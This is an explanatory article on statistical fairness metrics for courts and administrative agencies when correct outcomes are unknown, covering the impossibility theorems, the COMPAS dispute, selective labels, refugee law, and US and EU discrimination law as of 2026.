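# Fairness metrics for legal and administrative decisions when the correct outcome is unknown

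## What fairness metrics measure and which of them need a true outcome

Fairness metrics are statistics that compare how a decision procedure treats different groups of people. Some compare how often each group receives a certain decision, such as the share of men and of women whose benefit claims an office refuses. Others compare how often the procedure makes mistakes about each group, so they require knowing the correct outcomes. The calculations are the same whether a model or an official makes the decision. Researchers worked out early versions in the 1960s and 1970s for educational and employment tests, and found that several plausible definitions of fairness could not hold at the same time, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). Computer scientists took up the subject in the 2010s, when statistical models built from past cases were spreading in courts, banks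 and public agencies.

Most of the machine-learning literature assumes that the correct outcome is known. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two of the standard fairness definitions, both of which require a dataset that lists each person's characteristics, group and true outcome. This is reasonable for loans, since the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but often not for legal decisions. When a judge refuses bail based on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released, the defendant stays in jail and the forecast can't be tested. An asylum tribunal decides whether an applicant would face persecution at home, and the file records the tribunal's conclusion, which may be wrong.

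The true outcome, Y*, is the fact or correct legal result that a decision should reflect, whether or not anyone recorded it. The recorded outcome, Y, is whatever the data contain in its place. D is the official's decision, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is a model's output. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members for whom the outcome in question is positive.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose that a court runs a risk tool on 100 defendants and releases every one of them, and that an all-knowing observer writes down who commits an offence before trial. The tool flags some defendants as high risk (Ŷ=1). "Positive" here means only that the thing the tool looks for is present, however unwelcome it is. Setting the flags against the observer's list gives a confusion matrix:

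| | Flagged (Ŷ=1) | Not flagged (Ŷ=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends (Y*=1) | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives | 40 |
| Does not offend (Y*=0) | 20 false positives | 40 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The common metrics are all ratios of these cells and differ mainly in their denominators. The decision rate is the share of all people that the tool flags, 50/100 = 0.50. The true positive rate (TPR, also "recall") is the share of actual offenders that it flags, 30/40 = 0.75, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual offenders that it does not flag, 10/40 = 0.25. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-offenders that it flags, 20/60 = 0.33.

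Other ratios are calculated among the people flagged rather than among people with the same outcome. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do offend, 30/50 = 0.60. The false discovery rate is the share who do not, 20/50 = 0.40. People often confuse the false discovery rate with the false positive rate because both have the same 20 defendants in the numerator. A tool with a 33 per cent false positive rate can be wrong in two of every five flags, as it is here. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, expresses these ratios as conditional probabilities. The true positive rate is P(Ŷ=1 | Y*=1), the probability of a flag given an offence, and swapping the event and the condition gives the PPV, P(Y*=1 | Ŷ=1).

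Without the observer, the court knows only the bottom row of the matrix, which shows that the tool flagged 50 people. Even if the court also knew the base rate, 40 offenders in 100, the 50 flagged people could include all 40 offenders or none of them, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### The criteria, and what each requires

A fairness criterion requires one of these ratios to be equal across groups. G denotes the group, which is either a or b. For an official's rulings, D replaces Ŷ throughout.

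Demographic parity requires equal decision rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=b)

The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026), from the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on the metric. Hardt and colleagues object that an institution can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also point out that where base rates really differ, even a perfect tool, one with Ŷ = Y* for every person, violates demographic parity. For example, *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023), a study of American immigration courts, sets group parity aside because applicants of different nationalities can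 be expected to have different grant rates.

Conditional parity is a response to that kind of difference. It requires equal decision rates among people who share some stated legitimate characteristics L:

P(Ŷ=1 | L=l, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | L=l, G=b), for every value l

*Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the open-source software library Fairlearn, retells the classic example of graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but the difference mostly disappeared within departments because women had applied to the more competitive ones. Of 85 departments, four showed bias against women and six against men. Conditional parity also needs no true outcome, but someone has to decide which characteristics are legitimate to condition on, and that cannot be determined from the data.

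Equalized odds and equal opportunity both come from Hardt and colleagues. Equalized odds requires the tool to flag people at equal rates once the true outcome is fixed:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y*=y, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y*=y, G=b), for y = 1 and y = 0

In other words, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. In Hardt and colleagues' loan example, the positive outcome is repayment, so equal opportunity protects people who would repay. With a tool that predicts offending, the same formula requires only that the tool catch offenders equally well in both groups. The people with a grievance are then the non-offenders it wrongly flags, and those errors appear in the false positive rate, which equal opportunity does not constrain. What it means for a legal tool to "satisfy equal opportunity" therefore depends on which outcome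 its makers coded as 1.

Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y*=1 | Ŷ=1, G=a) = P(Y*=1 | Ŷ=1, G=b)

Calibration applies to a score S rather than a yes-or-no flag. At every value of the score, the outcome rate must be the same in both groups:

P(Y*=1 | S=s, G=a) = P(Y*=1 | S=s, G=b), for every s

A stricter version also requires the score to equal that rate, so that 15 per cent of the people with a score of 0.15 turn out positive. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff. Suppose the tool flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and in both groups 60 per cent of the people with the first score and 90 per cent of those with the second turn out positive. If nine in ten of the flagged people in group a have a score of 0.9, and nine in ten in group b have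 a score of 0.6, the positive predictive values are 0.87 for group a and 0.63 for group b.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Does it need Y*? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decision rate | No |
| Conditional parity | Decision rate among people with the same legitimate characteristics | No, but it needs a record of those characteristics |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Yes, including for people the tool did not flag |
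| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Yes, for everyone |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | Yes, but only for flagged people |
| Calibration | Outcome rate at each score | Yes, across the whole range of scores |

A welfare office that investigates every flagged claim, and no others, learns how many of its flags were right. It can then compare the predictive value of its flags across groups, but it cannot compute a true positive rate for any group because it doesn't know how many irregular claims it left unflagged.

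The choice of criterion depends on how a decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look. That suggestion is weaker in administration, since an investigation can itself be a burden. Wilms and Heitz (2026) argue more generally in *Fairness vs Performance* that the standard ratios count decisions and ignore their effects. A medical treatment may help patients who have the disease and harm those who do not, but a selection rate counts both the same way. The ratios also cannot explain why a gap between groups exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different underlying causes can produce identical statistics for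 outcome, prediction and group, even though people might judge those situations quite differently.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that four of the quantities above are locked together by a short piece of algebra. Take a group of N people. The number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR), and the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR. Among the flagged, false positives stand to true positives in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV. Put the three statements together, cancel N, and the result is

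FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For the 100 defendants above, 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 gives 0.33, which matches the matrix. The consequence appears with two groups. Give both a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, and let the base rates be 0.5 and 0.3. With 100 people in each group the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| True positives | 30 | 18 |
| False negatives | 20 | 12 |
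| False positives | 20 | 12 |
| True negatives | 30 | 58 |
| PPV | 30/50 = 0.60 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| FNR | 20/50 = 0.40 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| FPR | 20/50 = 0.40 | 12/70 = 0.17 |

The PPV is the same in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of offenders in each, yet a non-offender in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. This is because group B has fewer offenders, so the tool makes fewer correct flags there. With the same PPV, it also makes fewer wrong flags, and these are spread over more non-offenders.

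So if base rates differ and the PPV is equal across groups, the two error rates cannot both be equal at that cutoff unless every flag is correct. A tool whose flags are all correct has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of zero in any group, even if it misses many cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered three requirements: calibration in the strict sense, equal average scores across the two groups among people whose outcome is positive, and equal average scores across the groups among people whose outcome is negative. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human assessors as well as to an algorithm.

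Bargh and colleagues show that demographic parity is compatible with equalized odds only when base rates match or when the tool is guessing. In their invented example, a third of a bank's experienced workers repay their mortgages, compared with a tenth of its young workers. If the bank preselects 30 per cent of the good payers and 30 per cent of the bad payers in each group, it meets both criteria but does no better than random selection. They recommend checking whether base rates are balanced before relying on demographic parity. This advice is sound, but it is hard to follow when true outcomes are unknown, which is when demographic parity is most attractive, because calculating a base rate requires those outcomes.

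Chouldechova's options are to keep the predictive values equal and let one of the error rates differ, or to equalize both error rates and let the predictive values differ. In the example, raising group B's false positive rate to 0.40 while holding its false negative rate constant would mean flagging 46 people instead of 30. Of those 46, 18 offend, so the group's PPV would drop from 0.60 to 0.39. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible metrics at once. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that the closer a score comes to meeting all three of their conditions, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Mathematics does not determine how much deviation from equality a tribunal or agency can accept.

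The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people as deciding whether to comply based on the consequences of being classified one way or the other. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then sometimes both hold. But if compliance is harder across the board for one group, the paper's solution requires the same classification to have different consequences for different groups, and it is hard to imagine a criminal court doing that openly.

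Matsui Smola and Smola prove that passing any finite list of fairness tests cannot certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another one. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates. Their standard is strict, since any statistical difference between the groups counts as a potential violation. They also show that approximate fairness is still attainable.

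### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on, among other things, their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants whom the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. As its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, ProPublica treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending and compared these predictions with new arrests over two years.

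| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the middle rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, while white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than black ones to have received a lower-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that this was the wrong test and pointed to the bottom row, where the tool came close to predictive parity. Other researchers added that the scores were well calibrated by race.

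Both sides had their figures right. Because the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, a tool with near-equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates. Substituting the Black defendants' base rate into the identity, while keeping the white defendants' predictive value and false negative rate, raises the false positive rate from 23 to 38 per cent. Chouldechova calculates that to equalize the false positive rates while holding predictive values equal, the tool would have had to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders.

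The theorem explains the disagreement but does not establish which side was right. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Manish Raghavan likewise writes that his theorem does not necessarily resolve the dispute, and he observes that abandoning algorithms would not help, since a judge who forecasts risk faces the same constraint. An error in the outcome record can affect some metrics much more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset had inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake considerably distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

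### Four ways in which the truth is missing

The imaginary court had an observer who knew everything and a judge who released everybody. Real courts lack one or both, and each absence leaves a different kind of gap in the data.

Sometimes the data contain a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the true outcome. The COMPAS figures above are all based on arrests, whereas the harm at issue in bail law is offending. Chouldechova acknowledges this gap, citing FBI statistics that show police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some people in the "did not reoffend" row therefore probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, comparing error rates can overstate or understate the disparity between them. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) reanalysed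 COMPAS assuming that some offending was hidden, and found that the true disparities could be larger than the measured ones.

In other settings, the outcome is visible only for people who received a particular decision, a problem known as selective labels. Bail is again the standard example. A detained defendant has no opportunity to offend in the community or miss a court date, so outcomes are missing for the people the judge thought dangerous. The court can count how many released defendants were arrested or missed a court date, but it cannot find out how many detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. A welfare office that investigates only flagged claims has the reverse problem, since it can check the people it acted against but not those it left alone. Bail data usually have a proxy problem as well, because they record released defendants' arrests rather than their actual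 offences.

Often the only record is the past decision. Researchers who train models to predict court judgments use the judgments as the correct answers. *FairLex* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in legal text processing that includes cases from the European Court of Human Rights and from Swiss and Chinese courts, states that the "ground truth" in most of its datasets is only how judges interpreted the law in that jurisdiction, and is somewhat subjective outside trivial cases. If the label Y is the decision D, the officials' own false positive and false negative rates are zero in every group, so their decisions satisfy equalized odds however they ruled. A model tested on the same labels scores well if it reproduces the rulings equally accurately for each group, including any biased rulings.

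In the remaining case, competent lawyers disagree about the right answer. Asylum decisions depend on credibility and on whether a fear of persecution is well founded, and *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* compares judges with one another instead of with a correct result. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an analysis in which grant rates varied enormously from judge to judge, and in which the judge, date and court predicted the result better than the legal grounds did. Some of the judges may simply be wrong, and a careful rereading of the files might show which, so variation on that scale does not prove that the law has no answer. But where two well-reasoned rulings on the same file could reach opposite results, there is no single Y* to record, and a true positive rate has no definite value however complete the data.

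## Comparing decision rates, and what discrimination law makes of a gap

### Why agencies fall back on demographic parity

An agency that records which group each person belongs to can calculate demographic parity without knowing which of its decisions were correct. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) noted in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* that this is useful in fields such as employment and criminal justice, where discrimination is well documented and reliable outcome data may not exist.

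Dutch public bodies use a version called demographic population representativity, which Bargh and colleagues describe. It compares a group's share of the people whom a procedure selects with its share of the whole population of interest. If students from one background make up 25 per cent of grant recipients, they should also make up 25 per cent of the recipients whom the agency picks out for an eligibility check. Write N for the number of people in each group and q for its selection rate. The two shares are equal when

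N_a / (N_a + N_b) = q_a N_a / (q_a N_a + q_b N_b)

and this simplifies to q_a = q_b, which is demographic parity. Researchers have applied the measure to checks on Dutch student grants, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it in assessing whether profiling that selects people for investigation discriminates indirectly. The result depends on which population counts as the one of interest. A study of minorities in the criminal justice system could compare convicted people with all residents, with all suspects or with everyone whom prosecutors charged, and could find a different gap each time.

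The best argument for demographic parity is that it does not depend on labels that may be biased. Raghavan and Kim make this argument in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, though they are mostly critical of such tests. If a firm discriminated in the past and trains a model on its old hiring decisions, the labels include that discrimination, and a metric that treats them as correct will not detect it. Comparing selection rates does not require the labels, so it can serve as a check on them.

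Suppose groups A and B each file 100 benefit claims, and the law entitles 60 claimants in each group to the benefit. Officials grant 54 of the valid claims in group A, 36 in group B, and no invalid claims in either. A model trained on these rulings reproduces them exactly. Measured against the rulings, it has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Its true positive rates are 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B when measured against what the law requires. An analyst who has only the rulings can't calculate those two figures, but can see that the grant rates are 54 and 36 per cent.

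Suppose instead that the law entitles 54 people in group A and 36 in group B, and that every ruling was right. The grant rates and the gap between them are the same as before. Demographic parity ignores whether decisions are correct, so it cannot distinguish an agency that wrongly refuses 40 per cent of one group's valid claims from an agency that makes no mistakes.

Raghavan and Kim argue that a gap should prompt questions about its cause, and that the employer should then have to justify it. This is a reasonable use of the metric, but it only helps when there is a gap, and a model that chooses at random passes any test of this kind.

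Equal selection rates can hide unequal error rates. Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example has base rates of a third and a tenth. Suppose these are instead the shares of welfare claims that are irregular in two groups. If the welfare office investigates 30 per cent of each group and catches 70 per cent of the irregular claims in each, it must investigate 10 per cent of honest claimants in the first group and 26 per cent in the second. The selection rates are equal, but the second group faces more needless investigations relative to its size. If the office instead catches 70 per cent of irregular claims and investigates 30 per cent of honest claimants in both groups, its selection rates are 43 and 34 per cent, so it satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity.

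### Two offices

Conditional parity is meant to separate gaps that have a legitimate explanation from gaps that do not. Suppose a benefits agency's north office grants 80 per cent of claims and its south office grants 40 per cent, and each office treats all its applicants alike. Group A files 80 of its 100 claims at the north office, and group B files 20 of its 100 there.

| | Granted at north office | Granted at south office | Granted overall |
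|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Group B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

The ratio of group B's grant rate to group A's is 0.67. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand samples of this size. Within each office, however, the two groups have the same grant rate. The agency therefore falls far short of demographic parity, but it satisfies conditional parity exactly if office is one of the legitimate characteristics L on which the comparison may condition.

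Whether it is right to compare the groups within each office depends on facts that are not in the table. Perhaps the north office handles renewals, which are usually straightforward, and the south office handles new disability claims, which need medical evidence. Comparing within each office is then sensible, because it compares similar claims. But perhaps both offices handle the same claims under the same statute, the south office demands documents that the statute does not mention, and the agency assigns claimants by postcode, with group B living mostly in the south. Conditioning on the office then removes from the comparison the very difference that group B is complaining about. An official may also have drawn the boundary between the offices with group B in mind, which would be intentional discrimination. The table would be the same in all of these cases, so no statistical test on it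 could tell them apart.

Suppose a review of the files found that 60 per cent of claims were valid at both offices and in both groups. The north office must then have granted at least 20 invalid claims in every 100, and the south office must have refused at least 20 valid ones in every 100. If the offices made no other mistakes, group A lost 4 of its 60 valid claims and group B lost 16 of its 60. Their wrongful refusal rates would be 7 and 27 per cent, even though each office treats the groups identically. The review would show that the south office was too strict, but not whether the agency may assign claims by postcode or whether the cost of fixing the problem would excuse a delay.

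The metric is also a poor guide to a remedy. The agency could reach parity by raising the south office's grant rate to 80 per cent, by cutting the north office's to 40, or by distributing claims randomly between the offices, which would give both groups a rate of 60 per cent. It could also leave the assignment alone and apply different standards to the groups. If the north office granted 65 per cent of group A's claims and 80 per cent of group B's, and the south office granted 40 and 55 per cent, both groups would again have an overall rate of 60 per cent, and the agency would satisfy demographic parity even though both offices discriminated by group.

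### Refugee law

In the office example, group membership has no bearing on whether a claim is valid, but in refugee law it can. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A fairness metric would treat much the same characteristics as protected. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) warn in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*, a study of Canadian refugee decisions, that strictly applying statistical fairness metrics here may lead analysts to mistake lawful decisions for unfair ones.

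Suppose 100 people apply from a country that imprisons members of a religious minority, and 70 of them meet the Convention's definition. Another 100 apply from a country with little persecution, and 10 of them meet it. A tribunal that made no mistakes would grant protection to 70 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. To equalize the rates at 40 per cent, it would have to refuse 30 people from the first group who qualify and accept 30 from the second who don't. The 30 people refused could be sent back to the country that persecutes them.

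Nationality can be the reason for persecution, as when a state attacks a national minority, and it also determines which country's conditions the tribunal must examine. Comparing only applicants from the same country accounts for differences in country conditions, but their prospects may still differ because of a ground for protection, such as one applicant's membership of a banned party. A gap between men and women from the same country may be lawful, since tribunals can treat women who face a particular form of violence as a social group under the Convention.

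Article 3 of the Refugee Convention forbids states to discriminate by race, religion or country of origin when they apply it. A low grant rate for one nationality could reflect safe conditions at home, or it could reflect officials who disbelieve applicants because of where they come from, which the Convention prohibits. Barale and colleagues consider a disparity unfair only when legitimate, legally relevant factors cannot account for it. This rule is sound, but applying it requires knowing those factors in each case, and a table of grant rates by nationality does not include them.

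Equal opportunity would fit the law better than demographic parity. It would require the tribunal to recognize the same share of genuine refugees from every country, but would let overall grant rates differ. In the example, a perfect tribunal would recognize all 70 genuine refugees from one country and all 10 from the other. But measuring these shares requires a list of the genuine refugees, which asylum tribunals don't have.

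Some comparisons avoid the difficulty because they use factors that are not part of the definition of a refugee, such as the city of the hearing or the judge who heard the case. Gaps between cities or judges are harder to defend, although different cities and judges may also receive different cases.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule in the United States

American employment law distinguishes intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection to the jobs. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that Congress wrote the doctrine into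 Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

Raghavan and Kim explain how such a case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. This makes a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs, though very few plaintiffs win this way.

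A plaintiff can make the prima facie case with decision rates alone, but the rest of the argument usually depends on outcomes. An employer defending a hiring test typically tries to show that people with higher scores perform better at work. A plaintiff proposing an alternative has to show that it would serve the employer about as well. Both are claims about accuracy, but as Raghavan and Kim point out, an employer cannot observe how the people it rejected would have performed. Demographic parity therefore only postpones the need for outcome data in a disparate-impact case.

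Computer scientists borrow the four-fifths threshold from this body of law more often than any other figure. In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies stated that they would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.74, which is below the threshold. Employers cared about the threshold because falling below it meant they had to validate their tests, which is expensive.

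Raghavan and Kim stress that the four-fifths rule was never a legal rule. The agencies called it a rule of thumb for deciding where to direct their attention, and the Guidelines excluded its use for resolving individual complaints. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that it had been criticized on technical grounds and had served courts only as a rule of thumb. Federal appeals courts have also declined to treat it as the test. A ratio below 0.8 is sometimes enough for a prima facie case, but an employer can still be liable when the ratio is above 0.8.

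That caution is justified because the ratio does not account for sample size. In Raghavan and Kim's example, two firms each select 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown an adverse impact on men. Courts therefore look at significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Even at the larger firm, it would do so about one time in ten, too often to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. With very large samples, however, the tests can detect gaps too small to justify legal action.

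The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the process is. An employer that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants fails the four-fifths test, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90 and 73 per cent passes with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap is 17 percentage points. Comparing rejection rates instead can change the result, since the second employer rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Benefit offices often grant most claims, so a ratio of grant rates tends to make their disparities look small.

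The ratio of grant rates also depends on who applies, as the Guidelines acknowledged. Suppose an agency receives 100 claims from each group and grants 60 from each. It then runs a campaign in group B's neighbourhoods that brings in 50 more claims, and it grants 10 of them. Group B's grant rate falls to 70 in 150, or 47 per cent, and the ratio drops to 0.78. The agency now fails the four-fifths test, even though it has granted ten more claims from group B. Discouraging weak applicants from group B would raise the ratio.

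These problems get worse when developers use the ratio as a target. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that remove data from a model and rebuild it until it passes. A firm that chooses its own test data can also add well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group, or keep the dataset small enough that no gap is statistically significant. They acknowledge that pressure to reduce gaps also has a benefit. Models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in their selection rates, so a firm that looks for a less discriminatory model may find one with little loss of accuracy.

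Researchers now also apply the 0.8 ratio outside employment. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses it for bar examinations and lending, but states that it is a research convention, not a test of legal compliance. When the study used software to adjust decision cutoffs to meet a fairness constraint, disparity fell in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset that began with large gaps in decision rates, but rose in three of the four that began close to parity. An agency already near parity may therefore gain little from enforcing it more tightly.

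### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but the two systems do not match exactly. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, explain that direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It does not require intent, and a decision-maker can justify it only under a few specific exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The decision-maker can justify such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A Greek requirement that police applicants be at least 1.70 metres tall is a typical case because it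 excluded far more women than men.

The EU's Court of Justice has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about compensation for dismissal, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a requirement of two years' employment. The Court said these figures did not appear to show a considerably smaller percentage of women. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, so the four-fifths rule would have given the same answer, but women were 38 per cent more likely than men to fail the requirement. In a later case about cuts to large pensions, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, discounted an apparent disadvantage to older men, reasoning that it only reflected men's higher pay and greater share of management jobs. For Weerts and colleagues, the underlying question is whether a measure reinforces existing inequality, which a gap in rates does not settle.

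Claimants may not need statistics. Once they raise a reasonable suspicion of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the other side. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognize her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted her experience and published research on facial recognition as enough to shift the burden to the university, without requiring either side to calculate an error rate for the university's students.

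The most important step is often the choice of comparator, the person or group with whom the court compares the claimant. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer that bans religious clothing. If the court compares religious with non-religious employees, the ban does not disadvantage all religious employees, and the case looks like indirect discrimination at most. If it compares employees whose religion requires particular clothing with everyone else, the same ban disadvantages only the first group, and the case for direct discrimination is much stronger.

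Choosing a comparator has the same effect as choosing L in conditional parity. A group B claimant at the south office is in the same position as a group A claimant at that office, but a worse one than the average group A claimant across the agency. A court that accepts the first comparison will find no gap. Weerts and colleagues observe that the Court of Justice has not stated a consistent framework for deciding which situations are comparable, so an analyst cannot look up the correct L.

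Some groups also fall outside the law's protection. EU equality directives cover several characteristics in employment, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services. They do not cover income. If groups A and B were rich and poor claimants, the directives would not apply to a gap of the same size between them.

When a claimant establishes a disadvantage, the court examines the justification case by case. It considers how legitimate the aim is and how serious the harm is, and it rejects a measure if a less discriminatory one could achieve the same aim. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, shows how a measure can be challenged on these grounds without outcome data. The tax authority's risk model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, so non-citizens were more likely to face a manual check. The Dutch data protection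 authority counted that extra scrutiny as a disadvantage in itself. It noted that citizenship alone does not determine who may receive the benefit, because foreign nationals with lawful residence can qualify, and concluded that the tax authority could have used a factor that combined nationality with residence status. It based this conclusion on the entitlement rules, so it did not need to know which parents had made irregular claims.

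Outcome data become important again if the decision-maker defends a model by citing its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues warn that a court might accept accuracy on test data as a justification for indirect discrimination. If past bias has distorted the recorded outcomes, the model's accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well it works. The claimant will usually find this distortion hard to prove, because the decision-maker holds the data and knows how it collected them. This weakens the claim that demographic parity avoids biased labels, because the defendant can still use them as evidence even though the initial comparison does not.

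EU law also limits how an institution may close a gap. The Court of Justice has held that, until new measures restore equal treatment, members of the disadvantaged group should receive the same advantages as the favoured group. Cutting the north office's grant rate to 40 per cent would satisfy demographic parity but would be hard to reconcile with that case law. The obvious alternative is to raise the south office's rate to 80 per cent, unless the north office has been granting claims that the law does not allow. Applying different standards to each group is also risky, because the Court has accepted flexible quotas in employment but rejected automatic ones, and Weerts and colleagues think similar reasoning could apply to software that sets a separate cutoff for each group.

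### The law in late 2026

In the United States, federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has shrunk considerably since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's regulations on validating tests and on affirmative action were unlawful. The Justice Department's announcement of the opinion said that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because they could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

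The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII would also make cases harder to bring. Plaintiffs would have to show from the start that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and that neither outside factors nor the employer's other practices did. They would also need specific evidence of an available alternative that is less discriminatory and equally effective. In a case like that of the two offices, a plaintiff would have to separate the effect of the assignment rule from the effect of where people live. Proving that an alternative is equally effective would require outcome data, which the other side is likely to hold if it exists.

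According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain available. Employers can therefore still lose a disparate-impact case in court.

The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 Guidelines, the official source of the four-fifths rule. In July the National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Courts never treated the ratio as binding, so withdrawing it would not by itself change what a plaintiff has to prove.

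A separate proposal, which could matter more for measurement, came in July, when the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organizations give the government figures on their workforces by race and sex. Measuring demographic parity doesn't require outcomes, but it does require a record of who belongs to which group. As the EEOC explains in its regulatory agenda, Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so these reports are among the few things it can require.

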